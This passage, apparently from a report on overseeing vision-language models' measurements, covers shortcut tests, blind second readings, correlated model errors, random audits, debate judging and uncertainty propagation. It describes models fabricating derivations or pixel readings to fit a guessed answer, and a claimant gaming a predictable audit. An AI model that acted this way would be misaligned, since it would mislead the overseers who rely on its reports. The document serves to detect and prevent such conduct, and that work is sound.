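| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.8 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 22.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 | 31.6 | 39.5 |
| InternVL-3.5-30B | 45.4 | – | 12.1 | 17.6 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 | 53.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 11.6 | 25.9 |

The paper's text and table differ on some of these results, and the table's scores are the better guide. According to the text, removing the video made only a modest difference for most models, and changing the fact lowered most models' scores by 80%. In the table, removing the video lowered five of these models' scores by roughly a quarter to a third. The largest drops from changing the fact were 73%, for ChatGPT-5.1 and InternVL-3.5-30B. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, the highest on these questions, fell by 51%.

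The video helped most of these models, but they could get a large part of their score without it, partly because the scoring tolerances are lenient. An answer that is 55% off scores 40, so ChatGPT-5.1's score of 39.0 without the video doesn't mean its guesses were good.

The altered-fact scores look low, but they are far higher than a model would get by ignoring the new fact and repeating answers that were perfect for the original. When the fact is multiplied by five, the old answer is 80% too small and falls within only the loosest of the ten tolerances. With the other nine factors it falls within none, so the average score is 1 out of 100.

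ChatGPT-5.1 scored 15.4, about 27% of its normal score, so it seems to have followed the new fact in roughly a quarter of cases. By the same rough estimate, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it in half of cases, and Grok 4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B in two-thirds. Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly relied on remembered knowledge, which fits the result for ChatGPT-5.1 better than those for Grok and Qwen.

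Grok seems to have used a different shortcut. Its answers often followed the altered fact, but its score fell only 3.2 points without the video, as you would expect if it multiplied the stated fact by a typical ratio.

ChatGPT-5 scored 16.6 points higher without the video than with it. Failed answers may explain this, since Li and colleagues report that some models' services returned errors. Whatever the cause, ChatGPT-5's low score with the video is a poor baseline for judging the other tests.

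### Why step-by-step answers scored lower

In the step-by-step experiment, Li and colleagues split each question into four. They asked for the known object's size or motion in pixels, then the scale factor, then the target quantity in pixels, and finally that quantity in real units. They included each answer in the next prompt. Of the 21 models, 18 scored lower this way than when they answered directly, and ChatGPT-5.1's score fell by half.

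Li and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't read the intermediate values reliably and that early errors carried over into later steps. The final number is the stated fact multiplied by one pixel reading and divided by another. If a model reads the target 30% too long and the reference 30% too short, the result is 1.3 / 0.7 = 1.86 times the true value. A direct guess at the width of a car would rarely be that far off.

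Asking for each reading separately also makes it easier for the model to mix pixels from the original video with pixels from a resized copy.

*NICE FACT* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with the choice of method. The study gave six open models QuantiPhy's public questions and asked what each question required, such as a scale reference or tracking over several frames, and which of five standard formulas applied. The models chose badly, with F1 scores (which penalise both wrong and missing choices) mostly below 50% for the requirements and below 40% for the formulas.

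The models' numerical accuracy fell below that of direct answers when they had to use their own choices. Accuracy rose for all six models when Lan and colleagues supplied the correct choices instead. The correct formulas helped more than the correct requirements, and giving both helped most. Correct written steps can therefore improve an answer, but these models were bad at producing them. All six were small or medium-sized, so larger models may choose better.

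The models were also poor at identifying when an event happened, which matters for any speed calculation. Writing each frame's time as text next to the frame considerably improved their timing but not their choice of formulas, so an overseer who supplies timestamps reduces only one source of error.

An overseer who demands a derivation can check it, but the resulting number may be less accurate than a direct answer, which gives the overseer nothing to check. Asking for both in separate conversations is more useful than choosing one. If the direct answer for the sign's width is 65 cm and the derivation gives 120 cm, the overseer knows that at least one is wrong and that the derivation doesn't support the direct answer.

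If the model can use measuring software, as ChatGPT-5.1 did for the yellow car, the overseer should ask it to take the pixel readings with it. Current models may need less help, however. In Dan's rendered scenes, Claude Opus 5.5 placed most lower edges within 2 pixels of their true position, so the large losses that Li and colleagues found may no longer apply to the strongest models.

### Removing questions that typical sizes can answer

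*Thinking in Space* introduced VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about objects and distances in videos of indoor scenes. A program could score fairly well on some of these questions by always giving the most common answer. For example, answering "2" to every counting question scores 62%.

*ReVSI* (April 2026) rebuilds VSI-Bench. It excludes objects with almost fixed dimensions, such as toilets and beds, and deliberately includes unusual sizes of objects that usually fall within a narrow range, such as refrigerators. The researchers also remeasured the objects by hand, because VSI-Bench took its dimensions from noisy 3D scans.

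The table compares the score from always giving the most common answer with that of GPT-5.2. All scores use tolerances from 50% to 5%.

| Question | Most common answer, VSI-Bench | Most common answer, ReVSI | GPT-5.2, ReVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 62.1 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Longest side of an object | 29.9 | 17.4 | 73.9 |
| Area of the room | 33.1 | 20.9 | 63.0 |
| Distance between objects | 32.0 | 40.1 | 41.5 |

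The changes made giving the same answer every time much less successful for sizes, but more successful for distances. The researchers had removed distances under 1 m and added longer ones, where a relative tolerance allows larger errors in metres. As a result, GPT-5.2 did hardly better on distances than a fixed answer. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, at 54.7.

For sizes, 17.4 is too low a baseline. A model that reads the word "refrigerator" can guess the typical size of a refrigerator instead of giving one answer for everything. To measure the effect of such knowledge, the researchers replaced the videos with black frames, which left the question as the only useful information:

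| Model | Score on object size, real video | Black video |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.0 | 50.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 70.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.6 | 0.3 |

The InternVL models kept about 70% or more of their score without visual input, even though they were prompted to answer from the video. So knowing the typical sizes of objects still helps on ReVSI, despite its unusual objects.

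The Qwen models' near-zero scores show that they didn't guess when the screen was black, but not that they measure when they have a real video. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 37.2 in QuantiPhy's test without a video, so it does guess under other conditions. QuantiPhy's prompt stated a fact and asked for a number, whereas ReVSI's told the model to rely on visual evidence. An overseer running the withheld-video test should therefore ask explicitly for a best guess. Otherwise the model may refuse even though it would have guessed the same number it gives with the video.

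A black screen also makes it obvious that something is missing. For its counting questions, ReVSI tried a subtler change, removing only the frames that showed the object to be counted, so the correct count was zero. GPT-5.2 answered correctly 99.2% of the time with a black video but only 74.0% with the rest of the room still visible. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 100% and 50.5%. People got every question right in both cases.

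An overseer could make a similar change to a measurement question without watching the video, if a program can detect the object and delete the frames that contain it. A model that sees only the remaining frames and still states the object's width is guessing, unless it says that the object isn't visible and calls the number an estimate.

Another test is to degrade the video. Lan and colleagues added random noise to their models' internal representation of the video, and performance fell. This suggests that even the small open models used the video to some extent.

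Other benchmark designers now screen their questions. Peng and colleagues removed the PhysVista reasoning questions that could be answered correctly without the video.

### Derivations written after the number

A model can guess a number and then write a convincing derivation for it. Pixel readings that appear before the result aren't reliable evidence that the model measured it, because the model may have arrived at a result such as 65 cm while processing the image, before it wrote the first reading.

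The experiments with written steps provide some indirect evidence. Lan and colleagues' models gave more accurate numbers after corrected choices than after their own. The steps a model writes before its answer can therefore influence the answer, though they may not fully determine it. The experiments provide little evidence about a derivation that someone requests after the model has answered.

A model can also give a number that differs from the result of a calculation available to it. Many of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed from SceneRuler's reconstruction in this way, so presenting the reconstruction as their derivation would have misled readers about where the numbers came from.

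The altered-fact test can reveal when a model has chosen its pixel readings to fit its answer. In the original record, the sign spans 130 pixels and the 90 cm door spans 180. The overseer starts a new conversation and gives the door's width as 80 cm, which is also a common size. The pixel readings should stay the same, and the sign's calculated width should fall to 130 × 80 / 180 = 58 cm.

If the model answers 65 cm again, it has to change a reading to make the arithmetic work. It might now report 146 pixels for the sign, or 160 for the door. The image hasn't changed, so a shift of that size in the same direction over several runs suggests that the model chose the readings to match the number. Readings that stay the same could still be wrong, because the model may misread the same edge every time.

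The overseer can also prevent the model from fitting the readings to a known answer. In one conversation, the overseer asks only for the coordinates of the edges of the sign and the door, without mentioning the door's width or asking for the sign's, and then calculates the sign's width. The model can still invent coordinates that match a typical door and sign, but the final number now comes from the coordinates and the door's width, and anyone with the image can check the coordinates.

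## Confirming pixel readings through observers who see the image

Checks on the text can't distinguish the true record for the 65 cm sign from the false one that moves its right edge from column 540 to column 590. To tell them apart, the overseer needs a reading from someone or something that has the image.

| Observer | Cost | Independence from the claimant | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second VLM that doesn't know the claimed values | Low | Partial, because models often make the same mistakes | It repeats the claimant's error or rounds the coordinates |
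| A fixed detection or segmentation tool | Very low once it is running | Good, unless the claimant used it or trained on its output | It outlines the wrong object |
| A person who sees a random sample | High | Good | Most readings go unchecked |
| Two VLMs that argue before a judge without the image | Several model calls per dispute | Partial | The judge believes a convincing but false description |

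A detection tool draws a box around each object, and a segmentation tool marks the pixels that belong to it. As long as the version of either tool stays the same, it applies the same procedure every time, so the overseer can measure its accuracy once on pictures where the objects' edges are known.

An upright box can overstate the width of a tilted object. If the sign hangs 5° out of level, the box around it is 135 pixels wide instead of 130, which gives a calculated width of 67.6 cm. With a segmentation mask, a program can find the corners of the plate and measure between them.

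### How accurately models place edges

Researchers usually score a box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect box scores 1, and many benchmarks accept any box above 0.5, which is far too lenient for measuring. If a model gets three edges of the sign's box right but puts the right edge almost 130 pixels too far out, the IoU is still just above 0.5, although the sign now appears nearly 130 cm wide. A threshold of 0.95 limits the error in that edge to 7 pixels, or 3.4 cm.

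*WeVisOne-VL* (Liang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports results at both thresholds. The table gives the F1 scores of Grounding DINO (a detection tool), Qwen3-VL-8B (a general VLM) and two VLMs trained to locate objects. COCO contains everyday photographs, and VisDrone contains drone pictures with many tiny objects.

| Model | COCO, IoU above 0.5 | COCO, above 0.95 | VisDrone, above 0.5 | VisDrone, above 0.95 |
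|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 69.8 | 23.0 | 55.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.9 | 14.8 | 47.7 | 2.0 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 70.1 | 19.3 | 63.0 | 3.2 |
| WeVisOne-VL-4B | 74.0 | 19.5 | 68.1 | 3.9 |

On COCO, every model lost about two-thirds of its score or more at the stricter threshold. On VisDrone, hardly any boxes were that accurate. For an object 30 pixels wide, the stricter threshold allows one edge to be off by only 1.5 pixels. Some of the loss may come from the benchmarks, since the people who drew the reference boxes could also be a few pixels off.

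Accuracy varies widely between models. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) tested 18 VLMs on drawing a box around an animal. Always answering with the average true box would score an IoU of 0.415, and 12 of the models did worse. Three versions of Qwen3-VL scored between 0.861 and 0.866. The two worst models mostly copied the example box from the prompt.

Suppose a model draws the sign's box with an IoU of 0.866. If all four edges are 3.2 pixels too far out, the sign appears to be 68 cm wide. If only the right edge is wrong, it is 20 pixels too far out and the sign appears to be 75 cm wide. If the box is the right size but 9 pixels too far to one side, the measured width is still the correct 65 cm. An IoU among the best in this test can therefore come with a width error of anywhere from 0 to 10 cm.

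Pointing scores are even weaker evidence of accuracy at edges. *LocateAnything* (2026) reports 83.9 for points on COCO, but any point inside the object counts as correct. *Talking Points* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and Avidan, 2025) describes VLMs as able to locate objects and regions but not precise points. The strongest models may do better now, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Dan's rendered scenes.

Rounding also causes errors. WeVisOne-VL gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1000, so one step is 1.9 pixels in a picture 1920 pixels wide. In *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability* (2026), Gemini and GPT rounded their relative coordinates to the nearest 10, and their boxes overlapped poorly with the true ones. On the 0 to 1000 scale, such rounding would put the sign's edges at 210 and 280 and the door's at 360 and 460, so the sign's calculated width would be 70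 × 90 / 100 = 63 cm. If the same objects were elsewhere in the frame, the result could be anywhere from 54 to 70 cm. The overseer can spot the rounding without seeing the image because every coordinate ends in zero.

### A blind second reading

In a blind second reading, another observer locates the same end points without knowing the claimed values. For the sign, the overseer can proceed as follows:

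1. Get the claimant's complete record first, so that the claimant can't adjust it to match the second reading.
2. Describe the end points in words, such as "the left and right edges of the blue plate, halfway up". Leave out the claimed coordinates, the claimed width and the size of the door.
3. Give the second observer the same file at the same size and ask for coordinates in pixels. Don't include an example with numbers that the observer could copy.
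4. Allow the observer to answer that the object or an edge isn't visible.
5. Compare each edge with the claimant's reading, then recalculate the width from the second set of coordinates.

The observer needs to read the image without knowing the claimed values, because a suggestion can change an answer, as it did when a user questioned ChatGPT about the spray bottles.

Many tools will draw a box even when the object is missing. Liang and colleagues tested this with descriptions that matched nothing in the picture. WeVisOne-VL-4B correctly returned no box for 67.4% of them, and Qwen3-VL-8B for 22.5%. LocateAnything-3B did so for only 0.6%, and Grounding DINO for none. Before relying on a tool, the overseer should ask it to locate a few objects known to be absent.

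Comparing only the widths isn't enough, because errors can cancel. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), a benchmark for reading instruments, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounting the divisions on a measuring cylinder but still getting the right volume, because a later mistake offset the first. If two observers agree that the sign spans 130 pixels but place its edges in different columns, at least one of them has misread the picture.

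For a small object, the overseer can have a program crop and enlarge the area around it. The crop needs a generous margin, because one that ends exactly at columns 410 and 540 reveals the claimed edges. The program must also convert coordinates read from the crop back to those of the original picture. Finding the right area is still the weak point. In *XRF-to-Optical Field-of-View Localization with Vision Language Models* (2026), VLMs had to find the area covered by an X-ray scan in an ordinary optical image. Proposing several areas and checking each one usually worked better than asking for the answer directly, but it failed whenever none of the proposals was near the right place.

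The end points should also be visible to the observer. The point on the ground directly below a hanging sign has no visible mark, so the observer has to work out where it is. *Contextual Observer Grounding* (2026) tested models on a harder task of this kind, locating points relative to an observer in the scene. Even when given that observer's view, GPT-5.4, the best model in this condition, had an average error equivalent to hundreds of pixels in the sign's photograph.

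### When the readings disagree

The overseer should choose a tolerance before comparing the readings. Suppose the claimant states an error of 1 pixel, and tests on pictures with known edges show that the second observer is usually within 5 pixels. Their readings of the same edge should then differ by no more than 6 pixels. If so, the overseer can keep the claimant's reading and include the difference in its estimated error.

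If the two readings are too far apart to agree, a third observer of a different kind should read the edge, again without knowing the other values. For example, the claimant reports column 590, a second VLM 541 and a segmentation tool 539. The overseer rejects 590 and recalculates the width from the other two readings. If no two readings agree, the edge is unconfirmed and the record doesn't support a width.

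Averaging is a bad way to settle a disagreement between readings. The average of 590 and 540 is 565, which gives a sign width of 77.5 cm that neither reading supports.

Asking another model to choose between two boxes doesn't work well either. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a study of how reliably VLMs report what is in a picture, found that when models made this choice, they judged whether a box contained an object, not whether the box's edges were precise.

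### Errors that models share

A second reading is only useful if the second observer doesn't make the same mistake. *From Seeing to Reporting* measured how often a second reading repeats the mistake when models click on a point in an image. The table gives the share of each model's errors that a second call repeated, to within a set tolerance.

| Model | Second call to the same model | Call to a different model |
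|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 83% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 73% | 48% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 29% |

Suppose 10% of GPT-6.1's readings are wrong and all the correct ones pass the check. If a second call to GPT-6.1 does the checking, 8.4% of the readings that pass are still wrong, compared with 4.2% if a different model does it. The benefit of using a different model is uncertain because GPT-6.1 made only 23 errors in the test. The different model detected 14 of them, so its true detection rate could be from about 40% to 80%.

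The study used a tolerance of 1.5% for these figures. In the sign's photograph, 1.5% of the picture's width would be 29 pixels, or 14 cm on the sign, so measuring requires a stricter tolerance.

Models from different companies can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so choosing two accurate models doesn't make their errors independent.

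The same problem affects VLMs. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) estimated that 17 VLMs from 8 families were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters on questions about images. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) includes examples in which three separately trained VLMs confidently gave the same wrong answer and ignored the relevant part of the image.

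Numerical estimates can share a bias too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small language models on estimating quantities without pictures. The models' errors on the same questions had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after reducing the influence of extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Averaging all 15 models made no difference to the bias in the main test, though it would have made the bias nearly four times smaller if the models' biases had been independent. These estimates were guesses rather than readings, so the result applies most directly to a VLM that guesses where an edge ought to be.

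A tool's documentation can show whether it shares origins with other tools. Liang and colleagues built WeVisOne-VL on Qwen3-VL. They took many of the boxes for its training data from the segmentation model SAM3, used Qwen3-VL to decide which boxes to keep, and made the masks with SAM2. Agreement between WeVisOne-VL and any of those three models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated tools.

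One way to avoid shared training is to use an untrained program. It can read the brightness of every pixel along row 322 and report the column where brightness changes most. It can't recognize a sign, so it may pick the edge of a shadow instead, but a VLM is unlikely to make that mistake in the same column.

### A checker that sees the image but misses the detail

An overseer might show a VLM the image and the claimant's record and ask whether the record is correct, instead of requesting a new reading. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested nine VLMs as judges of written reasoning about images and examined how far their verdicts depended on the image.

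In one test, the reasoning contained a false statement, such as the wrong value for a bar in a chart. The researchers edited the picture to make the statement true and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. The score was how often the verdict changed after this edit minus how often it changed after a harmless re-encoding of the picture, so a judge that ignores images would score zero.

However, a judge that looks at the image but misses the edit would also score zero. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore also compared the judge's ratings of the correct reasoning and the version containing the error, using the unedited picture. If nothing in the wording reveals the error, a judge that can't see the picture should prefer the correct version at most half the time.

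Llama-3.2-Vision chose the correct version for all 22 questions from one dataset, but its verdict never changed when the researchers edited those pictures. In the two largest datasets, with 204 questions, the typical judge responded to only about 54% of the edits to details it could read in the original picture. The newest judge, Gemini-3.5-Flash, did better, averaging 0.70 on the editing test and 0.87 on the unedited pictures across all four datasets.

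The study doesn't establish why judges miss edits. They may not perceive the change, or they may perceive it and still go by what they expect to see. In a follow-up with charts, making the edit larger didn't reliably help three of the four judges tested.

Replacing the picture with a blank one isn't a substitute for these tests. The four commercial judges from the original group changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the picture was blank but in only 57% when it was the wrong picture, so they seem to have reacted partly to the absence of a picture.

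Limited resolution is one plausible reason a VLM misses a detail. The model divides an image into patches and converts each into a visual token, the unit it processes. Liang and colleagues allowed at most 1,960 tokens per image, so each token in a 1920 × 1080 pixel picture covers about 33 × 33 pixels, or 16 cm of the wall with the sign. A token can contain information about where an edge lies within its patch, so patch size isn't a hard limit on accuracy. But *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026), which locates objects from a VLM's internal activity, reports its largest shortfall on the smallest targets, some of which may cover only one token.

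An overseer can plant errors to find out how small an error a checker notices. For example, the overseer could take 100 edges that a person has confirmed, shift 25 of them by 10 pixels and another 25 by 50 pixels, and ask the checker which are wrong. If the checker finds nearly all the 50-pixel shifts but few of the 10-pixel ones, its approval can rule out the false edge at column 590 but not an error of 5 cm. The overseer should also count how many correct edges the checker rejects.

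### Auditing a random sample

People are slow and expensive observers, so they can usually check only some of the readings. Suppose 5% of a claimant's readings are false and a person checks 60 chosen at random. Each has a 95% chance of being correct, so the chance that the audit finds nothing wrong is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046$$

or about 4.6%. The number of audits required rises quickly when false readings are rare:

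| Share of false readings | Chance that 60 audits miss them all | Audits needed to bring this below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every false reading. If the auditor notices only half of them, perhaps because the errors are small, the chance of missing them all in 60 audits rises from 4.6% to 22%, and it takes 119 audits to bring it below 5%. We can estimate this detection rate with the planted errors described above, for people as well as models.

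Khanbayov and Kurban relied on their own small audit, in which people checked 50 of the edited pictures from each of the two largest datasets and found all of them valid. At 95% confidence, up to about 6% of the edits in either dataset could still be invalid.

A random audit that finds no false readings puts an upper limit on their likely share, but it doesn't confirm any particular reading. If a claimant makes 1,000 readings and falsifies only the one that decides an insurance claim, a random audit of 60 readings has a 6% chance of including it. The overseer should check every decisive reading and audit the rest at random.

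The calculation fails if the claimant can predict which readings the auditor will check. Suppose the auditor always checks the first reading in each record. The claimant can measure those carefully and invent the others, and even 1,000 audits will find nothing wrong. Less obvious patterns cause the same problem. If the auditor checks only photographs because videos take longer, the result applies only to photographs.

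To prevent this, the claimant should submit all readings before the overseer draws the sample. The overseer then uses a random-number generator to pick from the whole set, including readings that are tedious to check. The claimant may know that 6% of the readings will be audited, as long as nobody can predict which ones. Corrections submitted after the draw shouldn't count, because the claimant could otherwise fix only the readings in the sample.

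### Debate before a judge without the image

When two models disagree about a reading, the overseer could judge a debate between them. Adhikari and Lapata tested this in the experiment described at the beginning, using four VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each and a judge with 32 billion. The questions came from three datasets covering perception, university subjects and mathematics with figures. Each debater defended only its own answer.

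They also tested consultancy, in which one VLM argues for its answer and the judge asks it questions. The table gives accuracy on the questions the VLMs disagreed about.

| VLM | On its own | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

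Debate improved on consultancy by 12.8 points for the weakest vision-language model (VLM) but only 0.6 for the strongest. In consultancy, all the VLMs except Qwen2.5-VL tended to convince the judge more often than they were right. In debate, a VLM's win rate was much closer to its accuracy.

The four VLMs were right about 42% of the time on average, so picking a debater at random would score about the same. At most one of two conflicting answers can be right, so a judge who always recognised the correct one would score about 84%. The actual judge scored around 59%, well above random picking, but still missed many correct answers.

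None of the three datasets is dedicated to measurement. The arguments may also be less useful for pixel readings, because one debater can only insist that an edge is at column 540 and the other that it is at 590. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model that describes the image falsely can mislead the judge, and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

An earlier experiment, in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), used pictures of handwritten digits that the judge, a small image classifier, couldn't see. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels of the digit, six in total. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about their values.

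The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to a digit at the start, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the debate. A claimant should likewise have to give exact coordinates before the checking begins.

An overseer can apply the idea to the sign by having a program with access to the file report the colour at column 565, row 322, halfway between the disputed edges. If the plate is blue and the wall is white, a white pixel supports the edge at 540 and a blue pixel supports the edge at 590. The overseer must control the program, since Irving and colleagues stress that debate only works if the revealed evidence can't be a lie.

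A single pixel could still mislead, for example if it falls on white lettering or on a blue poster beside the sign. Reading the colours of all the pixels from column 530 to column 600 gives stronger evidence and takes the program no noticeable extra time.

Judges may not need long arguments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Compared with consultancy, which has no critic, this improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, mainly by helping the judge reject wrong solutions. In those three pairings, verdicts based only on the opening statements matched those from the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

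In the successful pairings, the critic recognised correct solutions better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge often just summarised its objections. These judges could see the whole problem, but an overseer without the image can't check the objection "the edge is at column 540" by reasoning alone. A single objection followed by a list of pixel colours is probably more useful than several rounds of argument.

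## Working out the error and deciding whether to accept the number

Even when a second observer confirms every edge, a pixel reading is accurate only to within a few pixels. The reference object's size and the timing have errors too. If the derivation states these errors, the overseer can calculate, without seeing the picture, how far off the final number might be.

### Combining independent errors

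The speed of 54 km/h for the car in the earlier example came from the wheelbase $W$, its span $s$ in the image, the number of pixels $p$ the car moved, and the time $t$.

$$v = \frac{W\,p}{s\,t}$$

Suppose the claimant gives each one a standard deviation, which describes the typical size of its error:

| Quantity | Value | Standard deviation | Relative error | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
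| Wheelbase | 2.70 m | 5 cm | 1.9% | Versions of the same model differ slightly |
| Span of the wheelbase | 90 pixels | 2 pixels | 2.2% | The wheel hubs are blurred |
| Movement in the image | 300 pixels | 3 pixels | 1.0% | The front hub is blurred |
| Time | 18 frames (0.6 s) | Half a frame | 2.8% | The recorder spaces its frames unevenly |

Independent errors partly cancel, because they rarely all push the result in the same direction. For products and quotients, the relative errors add in quadrature, which means squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

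$$\frac{\sigma_v}{v} = \sqrt{1.9^2 + 2.2^2 + 1.0^2 + 2.8^2}\;\% \approx 4.2\%$$

The standard deviation is about 2.25 km/h. If the errors are normally distributed, 95% of them are within 1.96 standard deviations, so the result is 54 ± 4.4 km/h, or 49.6 to 58.4 km/h. The 50 km/h limit is 1.8 standard deviations below 54, so if the overseer knows nothing else about the car's speed, it is about 96% likely that the car was going faster than 50 km/h.

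A quantity that enters the formula squared counts double. The same 2.8% timing error would cause a 5.6% error in an acceleration.

For sums and differences, the errors add in quadrature in the original unit, not as percentages. If one bollard is 21 m away and another is 20 m away, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, their separation in depth is 1 m with a standard deviation of 0.42 m. Two distances with errors of about 1.5% therefore give a difference with an error of 42%.

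The record for the 65 cm sign gave worst-case limits instead of standard deviations. Trying the highest and lowest values of every input gave a range of 62.6 to 67.5 cm. *Some Methods of Estimating Uncertainty in Accident Reconstruction* (Batista, 2011) describes this extreme values method and three others. If each error is equally likely to be anywhere within its limits, its standard deviation is the limit divided by $\sqrt{3}$, and combining the standard deviations in quadrature gives 65 ± 1.3 cm at 95% confidence. The claimant has to say whether "±1 pixel" is a worst-case limit or a standard deviation, because the two lead to different ranges.

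### Errors that averaging doesn't reduce

Suppose the car is actually another model with a wheelbase of 2.55 m. Its speed is then 54 × 2.55 / 2.70 = 51 km/h. The claimant could repeat the calculation on fifty other pairs of frames and get about 54 km/h each time, because every calculation uses the same wrong wheelbase. An error like this, which has the same size and direction every time, is called systematic.

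With the correct wheelbase and the same 4.2% error, the probability that the car was going faster than 50 km/h falls from 96% to 68%. The 5 cm allowance in the table covers different versions of one model, but not a different model. An overseer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the claimant confused the two models can weight the two probabilities accordingly, which gives 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 68% = 93%.

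Averaging reduces random errors. If the claimant made the other three readings five times independently, their combined error would fall from 3.7% to 1.7%. But the wheelbase would still contribute 1.9%, so the total would be 2.5%, and using more frames could not bring it below 1.9%.

Measurements that share a reference object also share its error. Suppose a claimant measures ten fence panels against one door and gets 2 m for each, and the door's height is uncertain by 4%. The estimated total length of 20 m is then also uncertain by 4%. Treating the ten errors as independent would give 1.3%, which is far too low. The shared error doesn't affect the ratio of one panel's length to another's.

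Two readings can also share an error. In the car's calculation, the position of the front hub in frame 100 affects both the wheelbase's span and the movement. If the claimant reads it 2 pixels too far forward, the span becomes 92 pixels and the movement 298. Both mistakes lower the calculated speed, and together they bring it down to 52.5 km/h. The 4.2% is therefore slightly too small.

The ± 4.4 km/h covers only the errors in the table. It assumes that the camera recorded 30 frames per second and that the claimant tracked the same hub throughout. If the camera recorded 25 frames per second, the car was doing 45 km/h, well outside the stated range. The Forensic Science Regulator, who sets standards for forensic work in England and Wales, makes the same distinction in a warning, *Regulator's notification 02-2024* (2024). Measurement uncertainty deals with imperfections in the measuring, whereas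 catching gross human errors requires a check by a second person.

### Simulation

Quadrature works well for simple products with small errors. For other formulas, the overseer can use a Monte Carlo simulation, which Wach explains in *Monte Carlo Method in Analysis of Road Accidents*. The simulation repeats the same calculation many times with input values drawn at random from their ranges of uncertainty. The results show which answers are likely. The range that contains the middle 95% of them is the 95% interval.

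For example, the earlier ground point was 20 pixels below the horizon and 75 m away. If the 20-pixel measurement has a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the relative error is 15% and the simple rule gives 53 to 97 m. A simulation gives 58 to 106 m. The true interval is lopsided because a point 6 pixels higher in the image is 32 m further away, but a point 6 pixels lower is only 17 m closer.

A simulation can also handle shared errors. The program draws the position of the front hub once per run and uses that value wherever the position appears. It can also use the shorter car model in 10% of the runs, but it can't include an error that nobody has thought of.

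*Uncertainty Introduced by Image Projection in Video-Based Reconstructions of Vehicle Positions* uses simulations to study the patch of road that one pixel covers. The patches become extremely elongated near the horizon, so the error depends on the direction of the measurement. In the example above, one pixel at 75 m covers 3.75 m in depth but only 7.5 cm across. A claimant could measure the speed of a car crossing the view there fairly well, but not that of a car driving towards the camera. A single error percentage for "speed from video" would be wrong for at least one of them.

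### Test measurements with known answers

A more direct way to find the error is to measure something of known size or speed with the same method at the same place. Forensic examiners do this when they measure speed or height from surveillance video.

*Car Speed From CCTV Images* (Hoogeboom and Alberink, 2009) describes two designs from casework at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. In one case, two cameras of the same system had recorded a car. The examiners put a similar car where the original appeared in each image, had different operators repeat the positioning, and surveyed the positions. To test the timing, they started two clocks and filmed both with the first camera. They then carried one clock, still running, to the second camera and filmed it there. The variation in distance and time gave a confidence interval for the speed.

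In the other case, only one camera recorded the car. The examiners had the same type of car driven along the same path at several known speeds close to the estimate, and filmed it with the original equipment. They calculated each speed from the video as they had for the original car. The differences from the known speeds gave a 95% interval directly. This interval accounts for errors that nobody has listed, as long as they also affect the test drives, but the test wouldn't reveal that the original car was a different model.

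Height is harder because people don't stand still or straight. In *Body Height Measurement in Images* (2009), Hoogeboom, Alberink and Goos measured 22 people using three cameras of different quality. The agreement between repeated measurements depended strongly on the camera's quality, while the systematic error changed with its viewpoint. The results also depended on who did the measuring, so the researchers recommend repeating the work with different operators. They conclude that every new case needs its own tests.

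*Quantifying Measurement Variation and Evidential Value When Performing Body Height Estimations* (Alberink, Hoogeboom and Bolck, 2009) describes tests in which people stand where the perpetrator stood, in front of the same camera and in as similar a pose as possible. In casework, the systematic errors were several centimetres and varied from case to case.

Suppose six test persons appear 3 cm too short on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 cm (the numbers are invented but plausible). A perpetrator measured at 178 cm is then probably about 181 cm tall. Six people give only a rough idea of the variation, so the 95% interval is calculated with Student's t-distribution, which allows for small samples. The interval is ±4.2 cm.

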